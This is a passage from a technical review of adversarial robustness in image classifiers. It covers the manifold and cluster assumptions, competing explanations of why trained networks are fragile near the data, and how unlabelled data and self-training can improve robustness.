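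This is compatible with the much lower estimates of Pope and colleagues, because they measured dimension over the distances between neighbouring photographs, which are many times larger. Neither result follows from the observation that random pixels never look like a photograph, which Pope and colleagues cite as evidence for a manifold. Guth and colleagues estimate that natural images fill about 10^(−1.14 × 4,096) of the cube. A smaller cube in which every pixel can vary over 7% of its range has about the same volume, yet it has all 4,096 dimensions. Pal and colleagues proved that robustness requires a tiny volume, which does not imply low dimension.

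In the density estimated by Guth and colleagues, lowering an image's contrast raises its density, so any photograph can be faded to a uniform grey and then changed into any other without passing through a region of low density. If clusters are connected pieces of the region above some density, as in Rigollet's definition, then cats and dogs are in the same cluster. The model can't be used to determine whether real images are strictly disconnected, as Brown and colleagues believe, because its density is above zero everywhere by construction. There is also no guarantee that the training method gives a good approximation of the true density.

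*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) later extended the training method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) used the spread of densities to choose artificial training images.

### Images between the classes

Fading images to grey also shows how a gap between classes can close. A CIFAR-10 image whose values typically deviate from grey by 0.25 is at an L2 distance of about 14 from a uniform grey image. Reducing its contrast to 3.6% of the original shrinks that distance to 0.5, which is within the L2 budget. If a cat image and a dog image are both this faint, each can be changed into the same grey image within the budget, so no classifier can be robust on both.

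Many classes have more ordinary intermediate cases. The bar that turns a 1 into a 7 can have any length, and readers will disagree about some of the short ones. If 60% of people see a 1 and 40% see a 7, neither label is right for everyone. The label form of the manifold assumption allows such images, as it does the 6 that turns into a 9, but r-separation does not.

Yang and colleagues argue that ambiguous images hardly matter in practice, because standard datasets are clean and mostly lack dogs that look like cats. This is partly because of how people built the datasets. For CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky put cars in one class and large trucks in another, and left pickup trucks out of both. Abouelnaga and colleagues note that a few CIFAR-10 images are still hard even for people to classify.

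A small study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that classes are closer together than the distances between images in a dataset imply. Roughly one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted its label, although the attacks changed the images by only about a seventh of the smallest measured distance between images of different classes. Ambiguous images therefore exist well within that distance, even though the dataset contains few of them.

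### Which assumptions hold for which images

The table shows whether each assumption holds in raw pixel space. The entries for ImageNet are less certain, because the neighbour and clustering results above come from smaller images.

| Assumption | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes within the budget keep the class | true for nearly all digits | true for most images, perhaps nine in ten under attack | probably true for most images |
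| The nearest available image has the same class | true for 97% | false for about two thirds | probably false for most |
| Each cluster contains one class | roughly true, with several clusters per class | false as far as anyone can detect | probably false |
| Images lie near one low-dimensional manifold | roughly true, but the dimension varies by digit | true only over large distances | false at small scales for textured images |
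| Labels change slowly along the manifold | true and usable | probably true, but too sparsely sampled | probably true, but too sparsely sampled |
| A gap separates the classes | true of the collection, false of all possible digits | true of the collection, false of all possible photographs | true of the collection apart from a few errors |

The smoothness assumption holds for photographs, but they are sampled too sparsely for it to be useful. A cat picture is surrounded by other possible cat pictures, but the collection contains almost none of them, and Prach and Lampert's estimates imply that nobody could collect enough. The cluster assumption has a different problem, which more photographs would not fix, because they would include pickup trucks, which would start to fill the space between cars and trucks.

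## Why are trained neural networks fragile close to the data?

Networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 classify about 95% of unaltered photographs correctly, but almost none under a strong attack. A shortage of data can't be the whole reason, because Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% accuracy under attack with adversarial training on the same 50,000 images. The argument for robustness therefore fails at its fourth step, where the learner has to find a robust classifier that the data would support. A network can label every point on the data manifold correctly and still misclassify points just beside it, like the classifier on the flat moons that added 100 times the third coordinate to its score. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell point out that when the codimension is high, this can happen in many directions. High codimension explains why there is room for errors beside the manifold, but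 not why training puts the decision boundary there.

### Errors on and off a known manifold

It is easiest to test whether adversarial examples leave the manifold when the manifold is known. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) introduces a dataset with a known manifold, called FONTS. A program draws the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter by random amounts. For a given letter and typeface, six numbers determine the image, so the possible images form a six-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

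Stutz and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on these letters and attacked them with perturbations of L-infinity norm at most 0.3. When they searched for the point on the manifold closest to each adversarial example, they almost always found the original image, so the perturbations had left the manifold almost at right angles. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, where they approximated the manifold by a flat surface through each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

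However, random noise would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A random direction in 784 dimensions typically has only √(6/784), or 9%, of its length along a six-dimensional surface. Even a perturbation with four times that share would have 94% of its length perpendicular to the surface. So the errors are off the manifold, but the angle alone doesn't show that training makes the network especially fragile in off-manifold directions.

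Stutz and colleagues also looked for images that the network misclassified by slightly changing the six numbers that determine how a letter is drawn, rather than its pixels. Every altered image was therefore still a properly drawn letter of the same class. They found such on-manifold adversarial examples, but these were much harder to find than those made by changing pixels.

As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed, except on networks that had undergone adversarial training. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors. The pattern was the same on EMNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, the link between test error and on-manifold errors was weaker, which they attribute to the generative model they used to approximate the manifold.

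### A boundary that tilts

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, explain how a boundary can come close to the data in the simplest case, a flat boundary between two classes. They start with the boundary halfway between the class means and tilt it along a direction in which the data hardly vary. The tilt barely changes how the boundary divides the data, but it brings the boundary closer to the data.

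Suppose the data has a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the points, but it reduces the distance from a class mean to the boundary from 1 to 0.16. If the data did not vary in the second direction, the tilt would change no predictions, and the boundary could come arbitrarily close to the class mean.

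Tanay and Griffin tested this with support vector machines on MNIST 3s and 7s, using seven strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. With the strongest regularisation, the boundary was 4 degrees from the halfway boundary. With the weakest regularisation, it was 83 degrees away, training error was close to zero, and test error was higher than at intermediate strengths. The perturbations that fooled the least regularised classifier looked like faint noise, as they do for deep networks.

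They therefore hypothesise that adversarial examples in deep networks are also a symptom of overfitting. Stutz and colleagues' results are evidence against this, because more data should reduce overfitting, but ordinary attacks still succeeded about as often. The support vector machines also never tilted along directions in which the data do not vary, since such directions cannot help to fit the training labels. A neural network's output can change steeply in those directions for a reason other than overfitting.

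### Weights that training leaves alone

Consider a network with one hidden layer whose training inputs all lie in a flat subspace, as images do when their border is always black. Hidden unit j computes the dot product of the input x and a weight vector wⱼ, and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network adds up these outputs, each multiplied by a fixed number vⱼ.

For each training example x, gradient descent changes wⱼ by a multiple of x. Every change therefore lies in the subspace, and the part of wⱼ that points out of the subspace keeps its random starting value. This part has no effect on the data, because its product with every x is zero. But if an attacker moves an input by δ, perpendicular to the subspace, the network's output changes by about

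Σ vⱼ (wⱼ · δ), summed over the units that are active at x

The attacker can choose δ to make this sum as large as possible. Suppose half of the m hidden units are active, each vⱼ is ±1/√m, and the starting weights have variance 1/n for n inputs. If most directions lead off the subspace, the steepest of them has a slope of about √(1/2), or 0.7. A perturbation of length 1.4 can then shift the output by 1. An image with 3,072 values of typical size 1 has a length of about 55, so this perturbation is less than 3% of the image's length.

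In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved that when data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, standard gradient training leaves two-layer ReLU networks with outputs that change steeply in directions perpendicular to that subspace. Small L2 perturbations in those directions can therefore change the networks' answers. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, make the networks more robust. Both remedies shrink the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace, which is left over from initialization and which fitting the data does not increase.

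Untrained networks are already fragile. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that small changes to the input cause large changes in the output of networks with random weights, for any constant depth and a wide range of widths. When the data lie in a subspace, training does not remove this fragility in directions perpendicular to that subspace.

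Photographs do not lie in a flat subspace, though. CIFAR-10 images vary a little even along the principal directions with the least variance, so training does adjust the weights along those directions.

### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) describes how training might bring the boundary close to a manifold of any shape. In a fast first phase, the boundary moves until it nearly coincides with the manifold. In a slower second phase, it bends slightly to one side of the manifold near examples of one class and to the other side near examples of the other, forming shallow dimples.

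The fragile classifier on the flat moons has this kind of boundary, which runs 0.005 below the data where the classifier's score in the plane is 0.5 and 0.005 above the data where the score is −0.5. Shamir and colleagues argue that a steep slope perpendicular to the manifold makes training easier, because the dimples can be shallow and the boundary does not have to bend sharply between neighbouring examples of different classes.

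They observed both phases in small networks trained on a line in the plane and on a flat square in three dimensions. The boundary of a CIFAR-10 network can't be drawn, so they measured the average distance from the test images to it. This distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then fluctuated.

They also measured the direction of perturbations on real images, using autoencoders to approximate the manifold. The table compares a perturbation's length with the length of its component along the manifold. For a random direction, this ratio is about √(n/k), where n is the number of values per image and k is the dimension of the approximate manifold. The last column shows how much farther an attacker must go if every step stays on the manifold.

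| Collection | k | Ratio for adversarial perturbations | Ratio for random directions | On-manifold distance relative to unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

If networks were especially fragile off the manifold, the ratio for adversarial perturbations should exceed the ratio for random directions. It does so only on CIFAR-10, and not by much. The large on-manifold distances add little evidence, because if a classifier is roughly linear over such short distances, the last column should equal the ratio for adversarial perturbations, and it nearly does. Most of the sixfold difference on CIFAR-10 arises because 128 dimensions are few compared with 3,072.

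The approximate manifold is also crude. Shamir and colleagues report that the autoencoder's copies of CIFAR-10 images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while a perturbation of about 0.3 was enough to fool the network. The approximate manifold may therefore run in different directions from the real one at the scale of these perturbations.

Their pictures are more suggestive, because the part of a perturbation along the manifold often gives the image features of the target class, while the off-manifold part looks like noise. For example, the part along the manifold closes the loop of a 6 to make a 0, or colours the grass around an airplane blue so that the airplane looks more like a ship at sea.

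In a video also called *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Yannic Kilcher disagrees with the model and proposes a "stretchy feature model" instead. Salvatore and colleagues object that off-manifold geometry can't be the full explanation, because adversarial examples also exist on the manifold. Shamir and colleagues leave open why perturbations built against one network so often fool another.

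### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that this transfer between networks comes from patterns in the images that help predict the class but that small perturbations can reverse. Networks trained for accuracy alone use these patterns. Because the patterns are in the data, different networks learn the same ones, and the same perturbations fool them.

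*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to the next class in the list, then labeled the image with that class. To a person, every label in this set is wrong. But a new network trained on it classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly. Since the visible content of the images could only have taught the new network the wrong classes, it must have learned from the perturbations.

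Shamir and colleagues explain the same result geometrically. Suppose a network labels points above the manifold "cat" and points below it "dog". The altered cats then lie below the manifold with the label "dog", and the altered dogs lie above it with the label "cat". If the new network's boundary stays close to the altered images, it passes between the altered cats and the original ones and puts the original cats on the correct side. This explanation depends on the boundary staying close to the altered images, because a boundary along the original manifold would separate the altered images equally well but leave the originals undecided.

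*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran built perturbations that fool one CIFAR-10 network but not ten others trained from different starting weights, and compared them with standard perturbations. The table gives percentages for an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last two columns are for a new network trained on the altered images with the altered labels.

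| Perturbations | Fool the target network | Fool a freshly trained network | Accuracy on true classes | Agreement with the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Built not to transfer | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

The new network learned almost nothing about the true classes from the perturbations that do not transfer between networks. Leftover random weights would produce such perturbations, because these weights differ from one network to the next.

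In another of Nakkiran's examples, the data contain no fragile pattern. Every image is all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted almost every label, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its answer on nearly every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the training data. The wide gap between the classes thus did not protect the network once it had fitted the wrong labels.

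Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that fragile features cause all adversarial examples. They argued that as long as networks use such features, fixing other faults would not eliminate adversarial examples.

For photographs, fragile features and boundary tilting may be closely related. Prach and Lampert's network reached 85% test accuracy using only the faint directions of CIFAR-10, which overfitting cannot explain because the test images were new to the network. The boundary may tilt towards those directions because this helps the network classify more photographs correctly. An autoencoder that reduces each image to 128 numbers discards most of these directions, so Shamir and colleagues would count them as off the manifold in their measurements, even though the images vary along them.

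### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in how networks store features. A common view is that each feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity. A layer of 20 units has only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than 20 features if few of them occur in the same image. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, where activating one feature also slightly activates others whose directions overlap with it.

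An attacker can combine many small interferences between features. Suppose 20 units represent 100 features, whose directions have length 1 and are evenly spread, and the attacker can change the features by at most 0.1 in L2 norm. Changing only the target feature moves the network's estimate of it by 0.1. Changing all 100 features slightly, each in the direction that helps, moves the estimate by 0.1 × √(100/20), or 0.22. This gain is modest, so in a deep network the explanation depends on the effect building up from layer to layer.

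Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks with 100 inputs and 20 hidden units to reproduce their inputs. When each feature occurred more rarely, the networks represented more features and became more vulnerable, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per hidden unit. In these toy networks, superposition and robustness therefore affect each other.

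In ResNet18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because they had no way to control superposition directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, to compare versions of the network with different amounts of adversarial training. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which is consistent with less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training might instead confine a layer's activity to fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped as much as before.

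### How much of image space does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues study a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as all possible images for which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the image to raise the probability of, say, "cat" until it exceeds 0.9.

They compare these samples with real images using the participation ratio and the two-nearest-neighbour method, which estimates the dimension from each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. As in Pope and colleagues' method, nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension.

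| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Region of a standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Regions of the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The standard network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They argue that if the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, it must come very close to every other image, including pictures of dogs and airplanes.

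To show how dimension affects distance, they model the region as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random pixel values. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches about R of the way.

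For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. In a simulation with semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives about 11 for this case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A squared distance of 50 is still a distance of about 7, fourteen times the usual L2 budget. So in this model, increasing the region's dimension brings it much closer to other images, but not close enough to produce adversarial examples.

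Salvatore and colleagues then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies. The more robust networks generally had regions of lower dimension. Their regions were also farther from random noise, with squared distances of up to about 600, compared with almost zero for the least robust. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. Almost all samples from the regions looked like noise, except for some from the lowest-dimensional regions of the most robust networks, which were recognisable as dogs, horses or deer.

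The trends were the same on ImageNet, where a standard network's regions had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real images of a class. Results were also similar for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, whose region consists of all images with a similarity of at least 0.6 to a text such as "a photo of a cat". The region's participation ratio was about 2,650 for CIFAR-10-sized images and over 135,000 at CLIP's full resolution, where a meaningless string of letters gave much the same result as real descriptions. But real pictures typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to such texts, so this region excludes most real cat pictures and is weak evidence about how CLIP classifies ordinary images.

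The sampling method makes all the participation ratios hard to interpret. A network's probabilities change continuously, so any image with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of images whose probabilities are also above 0.9. Strictly speaking, the region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The participation ratio measures how the samples are spread, which depends on where the search starts. If the region is close to the starting noise, the search returns the noise almost unchanged, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. A ratio of 3,060 may therefore reflect little more than a short search. If so, the dimension and the distance are not independent tests of the hypothesis.

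The two-nearest-neighbour estimates for the networks' regions kept rising with more samples, so they are only lower bounds, though the ranking of the networks stayed the same.

Dimension and robustness are also only correlated. Nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional regions, and adversarial training may lower the dimension and raise robust accuracy independently. One network had a robust accuracy of 43.21% even though the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can therefore become much more robust while some of its regions still extend in nearly every direction.

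### Telling the explanations apart

The effects of adversarial training give little reason to prefer one of these explanations over another. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) finds that adversarial training aligns a network's gradients more closely with the data manifold, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that the training stops the boundary from tilting along low-variance directions. But deeper dimples or less use of fragile features could also change the gradients in this way.

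| Explanation | What to expect if it is the main cause | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting through overfitting | More data make ordinary attacks less successful | Hardly any effect on FONTS or EMNIST |
| Leftover random weights | Perturbations rarely fool other networks | True only of perturbations built not to transfer |
| Dimpled manifold | Perturbations are more perpendicular to the manifold than random directions | Slightly true on CIFAR-10, false on MNIST and ImageNet |
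| Fragile features | A new network can learn the true classes from perturbations | True of standard perturbations, but not of all |
| Superposition | Reducing superposition improves robustness | True in toy networks |
| High-dimensional regions | Reducing their dimension directly improves robustness | Only a correlation |

Fragile features best explain the evidence on standard attacks, because they account for both why perturbations transfer between networks and what a new network learns from them. Nakkiran's experiments show that fragile features can't be the only cause.

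Datasets with known manifolds would allow sharper tests. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) builds controlled collections of images to study how well models fit a manifold, and researchers could use similar collections here. If a network is fragile in directions where the images do not vary at all, features can't be the cause. Weights left over from initialization are a likely cause, and smaller starting weights should help. If the network is fragile only in directions where the images vary slightly, researchers could remove the link between that variation and the class. This would eliminate fragile features, but overfitting could still tilt the boundary in those directions.

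Researchers could test whether superposition makes a real network fragile by widening its layers without changing the training data. The extra room should reduce superposition and make the network more robust, while any fragile features in the data would remain. However, a wider network might represent more features instead.

The choice of attack also affects the answer. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes where small changes can cause errors from whether a particular attack can find them. Nakkiran's two kinds of perturbation had the same budget and fooled the same network almost equally often, but only the standard ones transferred to other networks. Researchers who test only one attack could therefore mistake one cause of fragility for the only one.

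## Does training on unlabelled data make networks more robust?

Ordinary training leaves a network's output free to change steeply just beside the training images. Unlabelled images give a learner more places at which to penalise such changes, and the penalty needs no labels. If a prediction is wrong somewhere within the budget, either it was already wrong on the unaltered input or it changed on the way, so

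robust error ≤ share of inputs misclassified + share of inputs whose prediction can change within the budget

Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, build their method on a split of this kind. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, point out that the second part, the error from unstable predictions, is larger. Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified about 13% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images and 54% under attack, so unstable predictions account for about 41 percentage points of its robust error. The same network is almost perfectly robust on its training images, but its predictions are not stable around new images. Training on new images without labels might improve that stability.

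Training methods that use unlabelled images differ in how much they rely on clusters, on the number of images, and on smoothness around each image, so comparing their results also tests the cluster and manifold assumptions.

### Penalising changes around unlabelled points

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, add a penalty to the usual loss. For each input x, labelled or not, the penalty is

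the maximum over ‖r‖₂ ≤ ε of D[ p(y|x), p(y|x + r) ]

Here p is the network's output and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Adversarial training finds the input change that most reduces the probability of the correct answer. Virtual adversarial training needs no label because it instead finds the change that most alters the network's current output, whether or not that output is correct.

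Following the gradient of D from r = 0 doesn't work, because D has its minimum there and the gradient is zero. Close to that point, D is about ½ rᵀHr, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, and the worst direction is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. The algorithm approximates it in three steps:

1. Pick a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of D at the tiny step r = ξd, with ξ = 10⁻⁶. This gradient is approximately ξHd.
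3. Rescale the gradient to length ε and use it as r.

Repeating step 2 from the new direction would bring r closer to the eigenvector, but one round was enough in Miyato and colleagues' experiments.

For a linear classifier with weights w and two classes, H is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, so a single round finds the worst direction exactly from almost any start. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 on the decision boundary and 0.0099 where the classifier is 99% sure, so a point on the boundary adds about 25 times as much to the penalty as a point that far from it. The penalty therefore favours low-density separation, because it is lowest when the boundary runs where there are few points. Miyato and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional example with 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points. After ten updates the boundary still ran through the data, and further training moved it into the gap. They compare the effect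 to label propagation.

Virtual adversarial training is a form of consistency training, which trains a network to produce the same output for different versions of an unlabelled input. Simpler forms add random noise or shift and flip the image. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, Miyato and colleagues measured a clean error rate of 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with virtual adversarial ones.

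Entropy minimisation, another common addition, penalises −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x), which is 0.69 when the network gives two classes 50% each and 0.056 when it gives them 99% and 1%. This encourages confident predictions on unlabelled data, which again pushes the decision boundary away from those data points. With a larger network, adding it lowered the CIFAR-10 error rate from 14.18% to 13.15%.

These are all clean error rates. Miyato and colleagues also examined robustness to virtual adversarial perturbations, but that was three years before AutoAttack. Two later groups adapted the method to the L-infinity budget and tested it against stronger attacks. Uesato and colleagues used 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, and found the adapted method about 6.5 points more accurate under a 20-step attack than the best method that used the labelled images alone. Carmon, Raghunathan and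 colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, found a gain of only about one point with all 50,000 labels and 500,000 unlabelled images.

Entropy minimisation lowered accuracy in these tests. On a smaller network, accuracy under attack was 53.6% without the entropy penalty, 43.4% with a moderate weight on it and 15.4% with a large one. Clean accuracy also fell, from 81.5% to 19.1%. A heavy entropy weight probably pushed the network towards confidently giving every image the same answer, because such predictions have zero entropy and don't change when the input is perturbed.

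Consistency under random noise can guarantee robustness if the classifier also uses noise when it makes predictions. Randomised smoothing adds noise to an input many times and returns the most common answer. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, no small L2 change to the input can alter it. Carmon and colleagues trained networks to be stable under such noise and then smoothed them. With labelled images only, they could guarantee 58.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity changes of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. Adding the 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels predicted by another network, raised this to 63.8%. Using those images only for the stability penalty helped much less.

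### Manifold regularisation without the manifold

Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, start from the graph penalty of Belkin and colleagues, which keeps a function from changing much between similar points. They argue that this penalty carries almost no information on CIFAR-10 because the images are too far apart. With a Gaussian weight of width 1, two images 9 apart, roughly the distance between nearest neighbours, have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁸.

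So they make their own neighbours. For each image x, they draw a random pattern ρ in which every value is +8/255 or −8/255, and penalise

‖f(x + ρ) − f(x − ρ)‖²

The two altered images are about 3.5 apart, and at the same width the edge between them has about 10¹⁵ times the weight of the edge between neighbouring photographs. Jin and Rinard therefore drop every edge between different images and keep only the edge within each pair of altered images.

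A penalty on random pairs would not normally stop an attacker, who can search for a bad direction that the random patterns miss. But if f were linear with weights w, the average penalty would be 4ε²‖w‖², and lowering it would flatten f in every direction. Jin and Rinard add a second penalty that makes the network closer to linear around each image. Their networks are linear wherever the same hidden units are active, so the second penalty applies to any difference between the units active at x + ρ and at x − ρ.

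The two penalties together gave 40.5% accuracy under the standard multi-step attack, 36.9% under a version of AutoAttack, and 70.0% on clean images. Under the multi-step attack, the output penalty alone gave 20.1% and the hidden-unit penalty alone gave 24.9%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network was more accurate on both attacked and clean images, but needed far more computation. For a smaller network, Jin and Rinard used exact verification to prove that 21.0% of test images were safe from every allowed change.

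Their method used no extra images. It also ignored how the images are arranged, since a graph without edges between images contains no clusters or manifold. Its robustness therefore comes from smoothness around single images, and it came with considerably lower accuracy on clean images.

### Why robustness can need more examples but not more labels

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained networks on increasingly large subsets of several image datasets. The networks needed many more images to reach a given robust accuracy than to reach the same clean accuracy. The researchers explained this with a model, simple enough to work through by hand, in which each of two classes has a Gaussian distribution.

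Each input has d coordinates. Inputs of class y, which is +1 or −1, have the mean yμ and independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Let d = 10,000, σ = 10, and every coordinate of μ be 1. The learner averages its examples, each multiplied by its label,

θ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

and classifies an input x by the sign of θ·x. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε moves every coordinate in the harmful direction, which shifts the score by ε‖θ‖₁, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, then

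robust accuracy = Φ( (θ·μ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖₂) )

and setting ε to zero gives clean accuracy.

With one labelled example, each weight is 1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise mostly cancels out when the network scores an unaltered input. The score favours the correct class by about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10,050, so clean accuracy is about 84%. But an attacker can change every input coordinate in whichever direction hurts the score, so the effects of the noise add up instead of cancelling. With changes of up to ε = 0.5 per coordinate, the attacker can shift the score by about 40,000 towards the wrong class, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%.

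With 100 labelled examples, the noise in each weight is only as large as the signal. The average lead is still 10,000, but its standard deviation falls to about 1,400 and the attacker's shift falls to about 5,800.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 labelled example | 84% | 0.1% |
| 10 labelled examples | 99.9% | 16% |
| 100 labelled examples | nearly 100% | 99.8% |
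| 1 labelled and 216 unlabelled examples | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

The last row uses self-training. The learner builds a classifier from its one labelled example, uses it to label the unlabelled examples, and averages those. About 84% of these pseudo-labels are right. A right one adds μ to the sum and a wrong one subtracts it, so the average is (0.84 − 0.16)μ, or 0.68μ, plus noise that shrinks as examples accumulate. The length of θ doesn't affect the classifier, so only the ratio of noise to signal matters. If a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong, each pseudo-labelled example is worth (1 − 2e)² of a correctly labelled one. Here that is 0.46, so 216 unlabelled examples replace 100 labelled ones. (The pseudo-labels also tilt the average slightly towards the first classifier, but in this example the effect is tiny.)

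Carmon and colleagues prove this in general. If n₀ labels are enough for a moderately accurate classifier, averaging needs about 4ε²√(d/n₀) times as many for a robust one. Schmidt and colleagues had proved that no other method using only labelled data can improve on this by more than a factor that grows like log d. Self-training needs only n₀ labels, plus a number of unlabelled examples that is within a constant factor of the number of labels averaging would need. If only half of the unlabelled inputs belong to either class and the rest are pure noise, self-training needs four times as many unlabelled inputs in total.

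Self-training depends on the cluster assumption, which holds very well in this model because the two centres are 20 standard deviations apart. If the inputs instead formed a single bell-shaped cloud with a flat boundary through the middle, the learner could still find the boundary's direction by averaging correctly labelled points. But if it averaged pseudo-labelled points, it would only recover the direction of the first classifier, including its errors, however many points it used.

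Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, in models like this one, more data can also widen the gap in test error between robustly trained and ordinary classifiers before narrowing it. Their result concerns accuracy on unaltered inputs, so it is compatible with a gain in robust accuracy.

### A general result without clusters

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, allow any distribution of inputs, not just bell curves, but assume that some candidate classifier has no robust error. Their method, which resembles self-training, learns an ordinary classifier from a few labels, uses it to label the other examples, and gives all the examples to a supervised learner designed for robustness. It needs about as many examples in total as a supervised learner would, but the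 number of labels can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor.

Unlabelled data can make a classifier more robust by showing which inputs occur. Suppose a cat picture and a dog picture can both be turned into the same altered image within the perturbation budget, but only one of the two originals ever occurs. A robust classifier must give the altered image the label of that original. A learner that can already label both pictures still needs to find out which one occurs, and an unlabelled example is enough to show this. With a thousand such pairs, the learner needs on the order of a thousand examples but hardly any labels.

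Darnstädt and colleagues proved that, for many sets of classifiers, knowing the input distribution p(x) reduces the number of labels needed for ordinary learning by at most a constant factor. Robust learning is different because the learner must know where inputs occur to know which nearby points need which label.

The result doesn't require clusters, but it assumes that some classifier has no robust errors. Such a classifier can exist only if the classes are separated by the usual gap of twice the perturbation budget, except for a negligible share of inputs. If the best candidate classifier has a robust error of η, the same small number of labels guarantees only that the learned classifier's robust error is at most about 3η, and getting close to η can take as many labels as supervised learning. CIFAR-10 falls into this less favourable case because some of its photographs no longer fit their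 labels after an attack.

### Robust self-training on photographs

Carmon and colleagues applied the same idea to networks, in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label the unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network on all the images with a robust method.

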